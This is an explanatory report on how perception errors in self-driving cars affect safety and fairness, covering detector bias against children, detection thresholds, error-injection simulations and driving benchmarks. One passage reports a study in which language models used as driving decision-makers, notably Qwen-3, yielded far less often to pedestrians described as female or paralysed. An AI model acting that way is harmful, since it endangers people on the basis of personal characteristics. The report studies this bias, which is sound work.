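Detectors miss some groups of people more often than others, and the evidence is strongest for children. *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. The datasets did not record age or gender, so two annotators labelled both by hand, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements. The annotators labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, which makes the test easier than detecting people on a street lined with parked cars.

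On average, the detectors missed 46.6% of children and 26.9% of adults. Every detector missed a larger share of children than of adults on every dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations. PRNet missed 61.3% of children and 44.7% of adults. Faster R-CNN missed far fewer of both, 28.3% and 6.9%, but it was about four times as likely to miss a child as an adult.

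Darkness made detection worse for everyone and widened the gaps:

| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 21.7% | 41.9% |
| Children | 43.8% | 68.5% |
| Men | 20.2% | 36.6% |
| Women | 20.0% | 40.1% |

The night figures for children come from only about 70 individuals. In a later version of the study, rain raised the miss rate by about 11 percentage points for both adults and children, so the gap between them stayed almost unchanged.

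Li and colleagues attribute the age gap to size, since children and missed pedestrians both tend to occupy small areas of the image. If size were the whole explanation, part of the gap would be a delay in detecting children. A child 1.2 metres tall looks as tall at 42 metres as a 1.7-metre adult does at 60. A car approaching at 50 km/h would cover those 18 metres in about 1.3 seconds, so it would detect the child that much later.

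*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) found the same pattern with different methods, testing 33 detectors on 589 labelled people, 7% of them children. The 24 most accurate detectors all missed children more often than adults, at about 1.4 times the adult rate on average. Brandão suggests that the training images contain too few children, and that children are harder to detect because they run, bend down and sit more often. Li and colleagues later removed up to 80% of the adults from their own data to check whether the small number of children had distorted their result, and the gap remained. But this changed only the test data, so it doesn't show whether training on more children would help. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), a paper on detecting young pedestrians with thermal cameras, still describes widely used detectors' performance on children as limited, and notes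 that traditional datasets lack age labels.

The finding on skin tone, which gave Li and colleagues' paper its title, has not held up. In the first version, the detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians an average of 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones. YOLOX and RetinaNet accounted for nearly all of this difference, with gaps of 31 and 28 points. The average gap for the other six detectors was about 0.2 points. King's College London's press release *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) publicised the overall average, and *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) repeated the conclusion in its review of earlier work.

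Li and colleagues have since revised the paper and renamed it *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The skin-tone gap has reversed and is now 0.44 points, which is not statistically significant. In dry weather, YOLOX missed 4.2% of light-skinned pedestrians and 3.5% of dark-skinned ones. The revised paper still reports an age gap, of 20.1 points.

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, had earlier found a gap that depended on how detections were scored. They ran eight models on images of 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. When a detection counted only if its box closely matched the labelled one, average precision was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. Under the usual, looser rule, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%. This suggests the models found both groups about equally well but located darker-skinned people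 less precisely. In a test at night, the models scored higher on darker-skinned people, but there were only 15 of them. Wilson and colleagues calculated that confirming a five-point gap would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. Li and colleagues' skin-tone data came from the same collection of images, so the two studies aren't independent.

Posture also affects how well detectors find pedestrians. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors did worse with people whose legs were together, whose elbows were straight or who stood side-on to the camera. The side-on result is worrying because somebody crossing in front of a car is usually side-on to it. Hiding a person's lower body also raised the miss rate more than hiding the head or upper body, and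 parked cars tend to hide the lower body.

All these studies used camera images and publicly available detectors. In the King's press release, Li's co-author Jie Zhang argues that commercial systems probably have the same biases because manufacturers usually build on the same open-source software. Brandão is more cautious and notes that most self-driving cars also have lidar and record the same pedestrian in many images as they approach. There is little evidence on whether the detection gaps found in single images persist over a whole encounter.

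### Equal weights and unequal protection

An ethical planner can give everyone's risk the same weight and still protect some people less. Planner A, from the earlier comparison, caused an average harm of 1 per thousand encounters with pedestrians it knew about and 200 with pedestrians the perception module had missed. For the more cautious planner B, the figures were 2 and 50. Suppose the module misses 0.5% of adults and 1% of children per encounter, and that the two groups are otherwise equally vulnerable:

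| Planner | Harm to adults | Harm to children | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 2.99 | 0.99 |
| B | 2.24 | 2.48 | 0.24 |

With the same detector, planner A does about 50% more harm to children than to adults and planner B about 11% more, although neither uses anyone's age. The difference in harm between the groups is the gap in miss rates multiplied by the extra harm a miss causes. A more cautious planner reduces that extra harm, so it reduces the inequality even without a better detector.

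Choosing between the planners now also means choosing between groups, because adults are slightly safer with A and children are safer with B. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, A has the lower average harm (2.09 against 2.26), so a utilitarian would choose it. Someone who gave priority to the worst-off group would choose B. A test with exact input would not reveal this conflict, because it would show no difference between adults and children for either planner.

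Giving children extra weight would not solve the problem, because the planner can apply that weight only to children the car has detected. Even if planner A never harmed a detected child, harm to the missed children would keep the average for all children at 2.00 per thousand encounters, no lower than the figure for adults. Driving slowly near schools would help more, since it also protects children the car has not detected.

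*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary coffee machine that serves young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or gender, but people could still reasonably call the result discriminatory. A detector that misses children more often than adults is a similar case.

### The ethical choice inside a detector

Someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be before the perception module reports a person. In *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) argue that this is already an ethical decision. They studied semantic segmentation, in which a neural network gives every pixel of an image a probability of belonging to each class, such as person, road or building. Software normally picks the most probable class. That rule is best only if all mistakes are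 equally bad, so that mistaking a person for road is no worse than mistaking road for a person.

Their alternative uses a cost matrix, a table that gives the cost c(k′, k) of reporting class k′ when the true class is k. For each pixel x, the software picks the k′ with the lowest expected cost:

Σₖ c(k′, k) × p(k | x)

With only two classes, let M be the cost of missing a person and F the cost of a false detection. The software should then report a person whenever:

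p(person) > F / (F + M)

If missing a person and falsely detecting one are equally bad, the threshold for labeling a pixel as a person is a probability of 0.5. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false detection, the threshold falls to about 0.048, so a pixel with a 10% chance of showing a person is labeled as one.

The same calculation can be reversed to infer from any threshold how bad a miss is relative to a false detection. Autoware's detector thresholds of 0.35 and 0.2 would imply that a miss is about 1.9 and 4 times as bad, respectively. These ratios don't show how much its developers value a pedestrian's life, because detector scores aren't exact probabilities and the system has other safeguards. But they are far below the ratio of 1,000 to 1 in the earlier braking example.

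Chan and colleagues compared three matrices on street scenes from Cityscapes, a public dataset. The "altruistic" matrix gives priority to people in traffic, and the "egoistic" one to the car's own passengers. The third makes all errors equally costly. The results for the class "person" were:

| Cost matrix | Recall, road area | Precision, road area | Recall, pavement area | Precision, pavement area |
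|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 99.8% | 41.1% | 99.9% | 39.4% |
| Equal costs | 95.0% | 89.9% | 93.9% | 88.4% |
| Egoistic | 70.1% | 93.9% | 54.8% | 95.1% |

The same network produced all three rows. With the egoistic matrix, the software missed 30% of what it should have labelled as a person in the road area. It also used the "building" label so often that only 15% of those labels there were correct. Chan and colleagues chose the costs by hand to represent extreme attitudes, so a manufacturer's settings would probably fall between them.

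The name "altruistic" is slightly too favorable. With that matrix, well over half of the "person" labels were wrong, and a car that braked for all of them would endanger cyclists and drivers behind it. A very sensitive detector can also make people less safe if engineers delay emergency braking to guard against false alarms, as Uber did before the Tempe crash.

A threshold can also affect some people more than others. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested each detector at four confidence thresholds from 0 to 0.75. As the threshold rose, the overall miss rate increased from 1.2% to 10.8% for Cascade R-CNN and from 7.2% to 60.6% for ALFNet. With Cascade R-CNN, the extra miss rate among people whose right knee was hidden grew from 1.6 to 12.6 percentage points. A higher threshold, which an engineer might choose for a smoother ride, would thus do the most harm to people who are partly hidden.

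Brandão calls the choice between detectors "value-laden" too, because it trades overall performance against fairness. In Brandão's data, the most accurate detector missed children at almost twice the adult rate, yet it still found more children than the next-best detector. Rejecting it for that disparity and using the next-best detector would have left more children undetected.

No fixed threshold suits every situation. In the two-path example, the planner needed to account for the pedestrian if the probability that they existed was above 0.4, but at the parked van, braking was worthwhile above 0.001. Passing the probabilities to the planner would let it weigh the possible outcomes in each situation, though somebody would still have to decide how bad each outcome is.

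### The certainty objection to trolley cases

In a trolley problem, a runaway vehicle will kill one person or group unless somebody diverts it toward another. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked people to make similar choices for self-driving cars. These cases specify who is present and what will happen to them under each option, so they assume accurate perception and usually certain outcomes.

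Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, calls the comparison between a self-driving car's decisions and a trolley problem "highly unrealistic". A trolley problem has a single decision with known consequences, whereas a car has uncertain information about the results of its actions, what other people will do and even its own surroundings. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids have also questioned the comparison, as have Martin Cunneen and colleagues, who focus on classification. Chan and colleagues add that robot ethics usually assumes the machine has accurate information about its situation, although most deadly crashes involving self-driving cars have been linked in some way to poor perception.

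A car may not even be able to tell that it faces a dilemma. Goodall describes a manoeuvre called a flying pass, in which a driver approaches a stopped queue at speed and moves into a turning lane at the last moment. In one study of ordinary driving, sensor data from this safe manoeuvre often looked the same as data from a near crash, so the researchers had to check video of the driver's face for signs of alarm.

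Suppose a car faces an unavoidable collision once in ten million kilometres, but wrongly detects one once in every million. Ten out of eleven emergency swerves would then be responses to false alarms. Even if the car's ethical rule led to the best choice in every real dilemma, these swerves could hurt more people than the rule saved. Mbrice and colleagues' 200 scenarios were all emergencies, so they could not reveal this problem.

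Defenders of idealised cases usually reply that these cases leave out uncertainty on purpose. If everyone agrees on the facts and still disagrees about what the car should do, the disagreement must be about values. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) idealises in this way, assuming near-perfect sensing to answer critics who expect better technology to make ethics unnecessary. Even a perfect car could be waiting at a red light, boxed in by other vehicles, when a distracted truck driver approaches from behind.

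Goodall's formula for the expected severity of a path X shows what the reply gets right:

f(X) = Σ s(x) × P(x | X)

Here s(x) is how bad outcome x would be, and P(x | X) is its probability if the car takes path X. In his example, a bus veers into the car's lane on a bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past, which will probably cause a worse crash but might avoid one altogether. If the worse crash is twice as bad as the head-on one, squeezing past is better than hitting the bus head-on only when the bus has more than a 50% chance of returning to its lane. An error in measuring the bus's movement changes P but not s, so people can discuss how bad each outcome would be without knowing anything about the sensors.

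Idealised tests can also reveal bias in the decision itself. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models 3,157 written descriptions of scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, varying only the pedestrian's personal characteristics. Qwen-3, a small open model, chose to stop for 61% of pedestrians described as female and 92% of those whose gender was not mentioned. GPT-4o, a larger and older model, stopped almost every time, with few significant differences between groups.

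Each description mentioned the pedestrian, so missed detections can't explain Qwen-3's behaviour. All four models stopped least reliably for people described as paralysed, and Qwen-3 stopped for them only 10% of the time. That result is harder to interpret, because a model might infer that a paralysed person was not about to walk into the road. Planners such as EthicAR can't discriminate in this way, because their input contains no personal characteristics.

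The reply works less well for rules that depend on who is present, such as the maximin principle, which ignores how likely a harm is. In a trolley case, everyone is known to exist. On a road, the perception module might assign one possible pedestrian a probability of 0.47 and another a probability of 0.05. If the rule counts both in full, the car could change its path to protect a pedestrian who is really a shadow. If it counts only those above a probability threshold, such as the first, the choice of threshold determines whose safety is considered. People's answers to trolley cases give no guidance on where to set that threshold.

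Rules about particular groups have the same difficulty. Evans and colleagues suggest that a car might always put the safety of child pedestrians before the safety or comfort of its passengers. An idealised case can show whether people support that rule. To apply it, a car needs a class for children, which the object lists described earlier lack, and its designers must decide how much evidence is enough to assign that class. If they require strong evidence, the car will fail to protect many children, but if they accept weak evidence, it will sometimes put passengers at extra risk because it has mistaken a short adult or a litter bin for a child.

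## Testing planners with simulated perception errors

The miss rates for planners A and B and the risks on the two paths past the pedestrian are made up. To find out how an actual planner handles a faulty object list, a researcher has to put errors into the list, but doesn't need a camera or detector to produce them. A perception error model is a program that takes the true state from a simulator and returns an object list with realistic errors. The main alternative is to simulate the sensors and run real perception software on their output. That takes far more computing, and *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that perception software does not transfer well between synthetic and real images.

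### From the true state to an altered list

With W as the true state and E as the error in the object list, an error model stands in for everything between the street and the planner:

PEM(W) = W + E

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2022), in *CoPEM*, build such a model from pairs, one for each condition c that affects perception:

PEM = {(d_c, p_c), c ∈ C}

A condition might be "10 to 20 metres ahead and half hidden". The detection part, d_c, sets the chance that a road user in that condition appears in the list. The parameter-error part, p_c, is a probability distribution for the errors in that road user's position and other values. A simulated drive repeats these steps:

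1. The simulator supplies the true state.
2. The error model finds the condition that applies to each road user.
3. It decides at random, with the probability from d_c, whether to include that road user.
4. For everyone included, it draws an error from p_c and adds it to the true values.
5. The planner chooses an action from the altered list.
6. The simulator carries out the action and checks for collisions against the true state.

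The researcher checks for collisions against the true state, because a pedestrian whom the error model has deleted from the planner's list of objects is still in the road. To simulate delay, the researcher applies the error model to the true state from a moment earlier.

Piazzoni and colleagues tested a planner with simulated perception errors in a scene similar to the parked-van example. A parked truck hid a pedestrian near a bus shelter. When the car came within 20 metres, at about 10 metres per second, the pedestrian started to cross at 1 metre per second, which put the two on course to collide about two seconds later. The planner came from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. The chance of detecting the pedestrian equalled the visible share of the pedestrian's surface, and the position errors had a variance of one square metre in each direction. In some versions, 20 sensor units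 outside the car, such as roadside cameras, shared their detections with it. A run passed if the car reached its destination and stayed more than half a metre from everyone.

| Input to the planner | Delay | Runs passed, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| True state | None | 500 |
| The car's own perception, with errors | None | 426 |
| With 20 outside units | None | 499 |
| With 20 outside units | 0.5 s | 474 |
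| With 20 outside units | 1 s | 323 |
| With 20 outside units | 1.5 s | 0 |

A researcher who tested only with the true state would have reported a perfect score. The 74 failures with the car's own perception come partly from blind spots, since the true state included the pedestrian even while the truck hid that person from the car. The failures also don't estimate how often Apollo would fail on real streets, because Piazzoni and colleagues explored about 30 scenarios and tuned this one so that the car would usually pass with the true state and sometimes fail with errors.

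The effect of delay agrees with a simple calculation. A car doing 10 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 8.3 metres to stop. A delay of 1.5 seconds uses 15 of the 20 metres, leaving only 5, so the car cannot stop in time. With a delay of one second, adding detections from outside the car left it less safe than using its own sensors alone, probably because the simulation delayed the whole combined list, including the car's own detections.

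### Gaps and lost tracks

In their 2020 paper, Piazzoni and colleagues set the errors by hand, which let them change one property at a time. For missed detections, they used a two-state Markov chain, in which an object is either detected or missed and switches between the two at random. With this chain, they could vary how often the perception module misses an object separately from how long each miss lasts.

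In one test, Apollo followed another vehicle to a red light. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the longest gap in detection had a much larger effect, and even with a low detection rate the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short. Recall counted frame by frame does not measure the length of these gaps.

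Brief errors had worse effects when a pedestrian crossed the road, because the planner has to predict that a person at the roadside will enter the lane, while a vehicle already in the lane is an obstacle whatever it does next. The model detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes lost the track, and with it the person's history, much as in the Tempe crash. As the chance of losing the track approached one half, Apollo could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake.

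Apollo also failed with a pedestrian standing in the middle of the road, even when the list had little or no error. Without a run on accurate input, a researcher might have blamed perception for a weakness in the planner.

### Camera, lidar and both together

For the *PEM* study, Piazzoni and colleagues learned the perception errors from data. They ran Apollo's perception software on nuScenes, which has 1,000 recorded scenes of 20 seconds each, and compared its output with the dataset's labels. They divided the area around the car into cells 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide, with four levels of visibility for each cell. For each combination of cell and visibility level, they estimated two probabilities for an object switching between detected and missed, and five numbers describing the average and spread of the errors in distance and direction and how the two errors are related. For cells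 with little data, they also drew on neighbouring cells.

They did this for a front camera alone, for lidar alone, and for camera, lidar and radar combined. Apollo then drove through three simulated scenarios, 500 times with each set-up. Piazzoni and colleagues considered a distance of less than a metre as severe as a collision:

| Set-up | Pedestrian crosses | Slower vehicle ahead | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
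| Camera | 99.2% of runs under 1 m | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Straight ahead, the camera's detection rate fell more slowly with distance than the other two set-ups' rates did, so a buyer comparing long-range detection rates might have chosen it. Yet the camera set-up nearly always failed to avoid the pedestrian. In the crossing test, it detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but the positions it reported were so far off that Apollo did not predict the collision. It did better when there was also a vehicle ahead, because Apollo drove more slowly with two obstacles.

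The 2020 tests had suggested that position errors hardly affect safety when a pedestrian crosses. Those errors were random noise with a standard deviation of at most 12% of the distance, whereas the learned errors could be larger and consistently off in one direction. The two studies also used different versions of Apollo. Whether position errors are dangerous seems to depend on their size, their pattern and the planner, so a general ranking of error types would not be very useful.

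Lidar alone and the combined set-up both passed every run, so the tests were too easy to distinguish them. The model also does not simulate detections of road users who aren't there, or errors in class or size. Piazzoni and colleagues consider its main limitation to be that each kind of error must be defined explicitly. They add that properly checking a model learned from real data would require physical tests of whether the car behaves the same way with the model as with the perception system it replaces. Checking that the errors have the right size and distribution is easier but weaker.

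### EMPERROR and the search for harmful errors

An error model that treats road users one at a time can't reproduce some common mistakes. For example, a camera-based detector may report one vehicle twice at different distances, or misjudge the headings of a whole row of parked cars. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate a detector's errors across a complete scene.

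Let S be the true state, M a map of the street and B the detector's list for the same moment. Because one scene can lead to many different errors, the network has another input, Z, which contains 32 numbers for each object and represents a particular pattern of errors:

B = f(Z, S, M), with Z drawn from p(Z | S, M)

During training, an encoder receives the detector's real output and compresses its errors into Z. The decoder f learns to rebuild the detector's list from Z, the true state and the map. Another network learns p, the distribution of Z given only the true state and the map. After training, the encoder is no longer needed. The researcher draws a value of Z from p, and the decoder turns it into a new list with plausible errors. The decoder also has 128 spare entries that don't correspond to anyone in the true state, so it can produce false detections.

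Hanselmann and colleagues used EMPERROR and simpler models to imitate three camera-based detectors, DETR3D, BEVFormer and StreamPETR. The gap between the imitation's precision and the real detector's was 15% to 32% smaller with EMPERROR than with the best simpler model. However, a simpler model matched the heading errors of two detectors slightly better.

The planner in the tests was a small neural network that learned to imitate human drivers and proposed a path for the next three seconds. A separate copy was trained on each detector's output, so each copy's training included that detector's mistakes.

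They then searched for errors that would make the planner cause a collision, starting with the most likely error pattern for each scene. Since every part of the system is differentiable, the program can calculate how a small change in Z would alter the planned path, and it adjusts Z to bring that path closer to another road user's true position. After each adjustment, it checks whether the path would hit anyone. If it finds no collision after 100 adjustments, it tries again with a different road user as the target, up to five times in all.

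Two restrictions keep the errors plausible. The search loses points for unlikely values of Z, and no number in Z may move more than κ standard deviations from its average. The collision rate is the percentage of scenes in which the planned path hits something:

| Detector | Real detector output | Most likely simulated errors | Search, κ = 1 | Search, κ = 2 | Search, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
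| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

The first two columns of figures are close, which suggests that the simulated errors affect this planner much as real ones do. With the widest search, the collision rate rose by 65% for DETR3D, 85% for BEVFormer and 75% for StreamPETR relative to the most likely simulated errors, and by 73%, 94% and 85% relative to the real detectors' output. The harmful errors mostly affected speed. In stationary traffic, for instance, they could make the planner accelerate or brake suddenly. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that this is because the training data contains so much straight-ahead driving.

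The errors behind these collisions were no larger overall than those DETR3D made on the same recordings, so they are believable. They are not necessarily common, because the search picks the combination of modest errors that is worst for this planner, and a detector's errors are not selected that way. The 6.2% rate is therefore evidence of a weakness in the planner, but a poor estimate of how often it would collide in practice.

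The test was also open-loop, so the planner could not correct its path when a better list arrived a fraction of a second later, and errors could not persist and compound. The result comes from only one planner, and its collision rate of more than 3% before any search is a sign of how basic it was.

Hanselmann and colleagues measured how much worse harmful perception errors are than typical ones, but they did not report a score for the planner with the true state as input. Their results therefore do not show how much performance the planner loses when a detector replaces the true state. The baseline of 3.2% to 3.4% might come almost entirely from the planner's own mistakes, as with Apollo and the standing pedestrian, or perception errors might cause much of it.

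### Scoring perception by its effect on the planner

Researchers can also hold the planner fixed and use it to judge perception modules. Philion, Kar and Fidler, in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), trained a neural planner on recorded trajectories with accurate object lists. For each moment in nearly the next four seconds, it gives a probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre square of the road. They run it once with the true list o* and once with the detector's list o, and add up the differences:

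PKL = Σ D(p(x | o*) ‖ p(x | o)), summed over the future moments

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

As a simplified example, suppose the planner gives braking a probability of 0.9 and carrying on 0.1 when a pedestrian is in the list, and the reverse when the pedestrian is missing. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76. Missing a pedestrian who is walking away behind a fence would probably leave the plan unchanged and score zero. Philion and colleagues assume that nobody reacts to new events during those few seconds, which keeps the calculation manageable.

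When they deleted vehicles from the list, planner KL divergence penalized the loss of close or fast vehicles more heavily. The standard nuScenes score barely changed, because it depends mainly on how many objects are missing. They also found 75 scenes in which the two scores ranked two sets of errors in opposite orders, and asked online workers which set was more dangerous. Of the 730 answers, 79% agreed with planner KL divergence. However, some workers' comments suggest they had not fully understood the task.

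Li and Yang object that a change in the car's path is a poor measure of harm. Detecting a cone that isn't there might send the car on a wide but harmless detour, while detecting a real cone slightly out of place might shift the path by only a few centimetres, just enough to hit the cone. Planner KL divergence would give the detour the worse score. It can also miss errors that do not change the path much. In one of Li and Yang's recordings, a false detection produced a jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of −76.4 metres per second cubed, against a typical limit of about 1 in either direction, yet the change was mild as measured by planner KL divergence.

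Their alternative measures how an error changes the planner's preferences. Let a* be the best action given the true state, a any other action, and U the utility of an action in a given state. With a list or belief q, the preference for a* is:

ξ(q) = E_q[U(s, a*)] − E_q[U(s, a)]

The effect of an error is ξ(q) − ξ(p), where p is the true distribution. The final score is the lowest value of this difference over all the actions the planner considered.

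In the earlier cone example, a collision has a penalty of 10 and hard braking has a penalty of 5. When the cone is actually off to one side, the preference for carrying on is 5. If the perception module places the cone in the car's path, the preference falls to −5. This change of −10 is enough to reverse the decision.

Some perception errors strengthen the preference for the right decision. Suppose there is really a two-thirds chance that the cone is in the way. Carrying on then has an expected utility of −6.7, and braking is better by 1.7. If perception wrongly makes the collision certain, the preference for braking rises to 5. Li and Yang point out that planner KL divergence cannot distinguish this error from a harmful one, because it treats any change as a loss. Their own final score doesn't reward the error either, because its maximum is zero, but the calculation behind it shows the change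 in preference.

The method can give surprising rankings. In one test, a car doing 14 metres per second needed about 30 metres to stop, and the perception module missed a stationary vehicle at various distances. Planner KL divergence ranked misses at the shortest distances as the worst. Li and Yang's score gave the largest penalty to a miss at 30 metres, because the car could not have avoided a collision at 20 or 25 metres anyway. That ranking is right if the aim is only to prevent collisions, but braking can also make a collision less severe. With steady braking, the car would hit an obstacle 20 metres away at about 8 metres per second instead of 14, which could decide whether a pedestrian survived.

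Ten human drivers compared 258 pairs of scenarios on which the scores disagreed. They agreed with Li and Yang's score over planner KL divergence 61% of the time and over the nuScenes score 82% of the time. Because 61% is not decisive, the argument about consequences is a stronger reason than the drivers' judgments to prefer Li and Yang's score to planner KL divergence.

Li and Yang trained a detector for 15 passes over its data. The nuScenes score tended to keep rising, but neither of the two planning-based scores improved much after the seventh pass, so the later training did not make the detector noticeably more useful to the planner.

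The scores from both methods depend on the priorities of the planner they use. Li and Yang warn against comparing scores from different planners and say that engineers should thoroughly verify a planner before using it this way. This dependence is more serious for ethical questions. If a planner's utility function gives little weight to cyclists, missing a cyclist will hardly affect the score, and the perception module will appear adequate even if it detects cyclists poorly.

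### Proving that a controller can tolerate misses

Simulations cover only the cases a researcher runs, but for a simple enough task, a mathematical proof can cover every case that fits the model. Yan and colleagues designed a cruise controller that kept a car stable in simulation with perception misses 43% of the time, and they also proved a condition under which such a controller works.

Let x contain the errors in the car's following distance and relative speed. The perception system switches at random between a normal mode and a missed-detection mode, with q_ij as the rate of switching from mode i to mode j. In each mode, a matrix A_i describes how x changes under the controller. The car is stable in their sense if the average of the squared error stays below some limit in the long run. This is guaranteed if there are positive definite matrices P_i, which convert the error into a single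 positive score, such that in every mode:

A_iᵀP_i + P_iA_i + Σⱼ q_ij P_j < 0

The inequality means that the score always falls on average, apart from the effect of measurement noise. The following error itself may grow during a miss, as long as normal perception returns soon enough to make up for it.

A one-dimensional version shows what this demands. Suppose the error grows at a rate of 1 per second during a miss and shrinks at the same rate otherwise. A miss lasts a quarter of a second on average, and during normal perception new misses begin at a rate of r per second. The condition then becomes:

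r / (2 + r) < 1/2, which means r < 2

Yan and colleagues' simulations used rates of 0.5 and 3, which correspond to missing the vehicle ahead 11% and 43% of the time. The simplified example is stable at the lower rate but not at the higher one. Even at the higher rate, the car detects the vehicle more often than not, so the error shrinks on a typical drive. But the average squared error grows without limit, because a few drives contain long runs of misses in which the error becomes very large.

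When the simulated perception missed detections 11% of the time and the vehicle ahead held a constant speed, all four controllers were stable, though the new one performed best. When the vehicle ahead kept changing speed, two common methods became noticeably less accurate. At a higher miss rate, the three other controllers failed, and collisions occurred within seconds. Testing at only the 11% rate would have shown differences in comfort and accuracy, but not which controllers were close to failing.

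Stability in this sense does not guarantee safety. If the average squared error in distance were one square metre, there could still be up to a 4% chance of being off by at least 5 metres at a given moment, which was the entire target gap in the simulations. The proof also requires the error rates to be known in advance. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that these rates may vary with weather, traffic and light, and that their model omits consistent bias.

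Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, add a bounded bias to perception, such as a sensor that always slightly overestimates distance. In their simulation, perception missed the vehicle ahead about 40% of the time. A standard car-following model never settled at the right distance, and some of its runs entered the collision zone. One of their own controllers avoided collisions, but its violent acceleration and braking would have made passengers very uncomfortable. Another, designed for performance as well as stability, drove smoothly.

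### What an error model leaves out

An error model can reproduce only the kinds of mistakes that its designers specified or that occurred in its training data. Piazzoni and colleagues' models produce no false detections because the researchers did not include them. EMPERROR learns false detections, but only from recordings made in Boston and Singapore. If those recordings contain few people crouching in the road, or few drives into a low sun, the model has little basis for imitating a detector in those cases. EMPERROR also works on object lists, so it could not have generated the error in San Francisco, where Cruise's software mistook a frontal impact for one from the side.

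Errors that depend on the car's own movements are harder to include. The grid in the *PEM* study covers some of these errors, because the model looks up each road user's distance, direction and visibility again as the car moves. A simulated car that edges left past a van may therefore have a better chance of detecting whoever is behind it. But the grid has no entry for how the car is moving. Hard braking tilts the cameras toward the road and a sharp swerve can blur their images, yet the model would use the same error rates as in steady driving. This matters most in emergencies, the subject of studies of unavoidable collisions.

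EMPERROR's test could not include such effects because every scene came from a fixed recording. Yan and colleagues' fixed miss rates exclude them too. To capture these errors fully, a researcher has to generate new sensor data along the path the car actually takes and run a real detector on it.

### Ethical planners have yet to be retested

None of the planners in these experiments was designed to share risk fairly between people. A brief search found no published study that reran an ethical planner with missed or false detections injected into its object list. Among the studies of ethical planners described earlier, Tolksdorf and colleagues came closest by adding uncertainty about positions and speeds, but their planner's input still included every road user.

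Geisslinger and colleagues have released their planner's code, so a researcher could run the test. CommonRoad lacks sensor data, but an error model needs only the true positions and outlines, from which a program can also calculate who is hidden from the car. The error model would go between the scenario and the planner. The researcher would then need to recalculate everyone's risk from the true state, because the planner's own risk estimate falls when the error model removes a pedestrian from its list.

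The most useful test would compare the ethical and selfish planners at several miss rates and report harm to pedestrians and cyclists separately. The ethical planner's advantage might shrink as misses became more common, if that advantage depends on precise calculations about people in the list. It might persist or grow if giving weight to other people's safety makes the planner leave more room in general. The results for Apollo and for the imitation planner in the EMPERROR study can't show which would happen, because the harm a miss causes depends on how the planner drives.

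## Comparing drivers given the true state with drivers given sensor data

To include the detector in a test, a researcher can simulate the cameras and lidar and run two drivers on the same roads, one using the simulated sensor data and the other using the true state. Researchers call the second driver a privileged agent because it has information that no real car could have.

### Privileged agents as teachers

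Most of this work uses CARLA, where the privileged agent usually serves as a teacher. It drives many routes while the simulator records its actions and the sensor data. A second program, the student, then learns to choose the same actions from the sensor data alone. Collecting training data this way is much cheaper than having people drive in the simulator. *VECTOR-Drive* (2026), for example, trained its driver on about 3 million frames from one teacher, PDM-Lite.

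PDM-Lite follows hand-written rules. According to *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025), the program finds a route on the lane map, adjusts it to avoid stationary obstacles, and brakes when it forecasts a collision. It makes these forecasts from every road user's exact size, position and motion.

### Scores on the same routes

The most popular test, Bench2Drive, has 220 routes of about 150 metres, five for each of 44 traffic situations. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the penalty for hitting a pedestrian as 0.5, so a car that completes the route but hits one pedestrian scores 50 if it commits no other infraction. The success rate counts only routes completed without an infraction.

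Two other tests use longer routes. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of up to about 2 kilometres. The Town13 test has 20 routes averaging 12.4 kilometres, in a town where the learned drivers below had not trained. The Town13 score adjusts for distance because penalties accumulate on long routes.

| Driver | Input | Bench2Drive score | Bench2Drive success | Longest6 v2 score | Town13 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
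| PDM-Lite | True state | 97.0 | 92.3% | 73 | 58.5 |
| PlanT 2.0 | True state | 92.4 | 83.8% | 75 | 13.4 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 83.5 | 67.3% | 23 | 2.1 |
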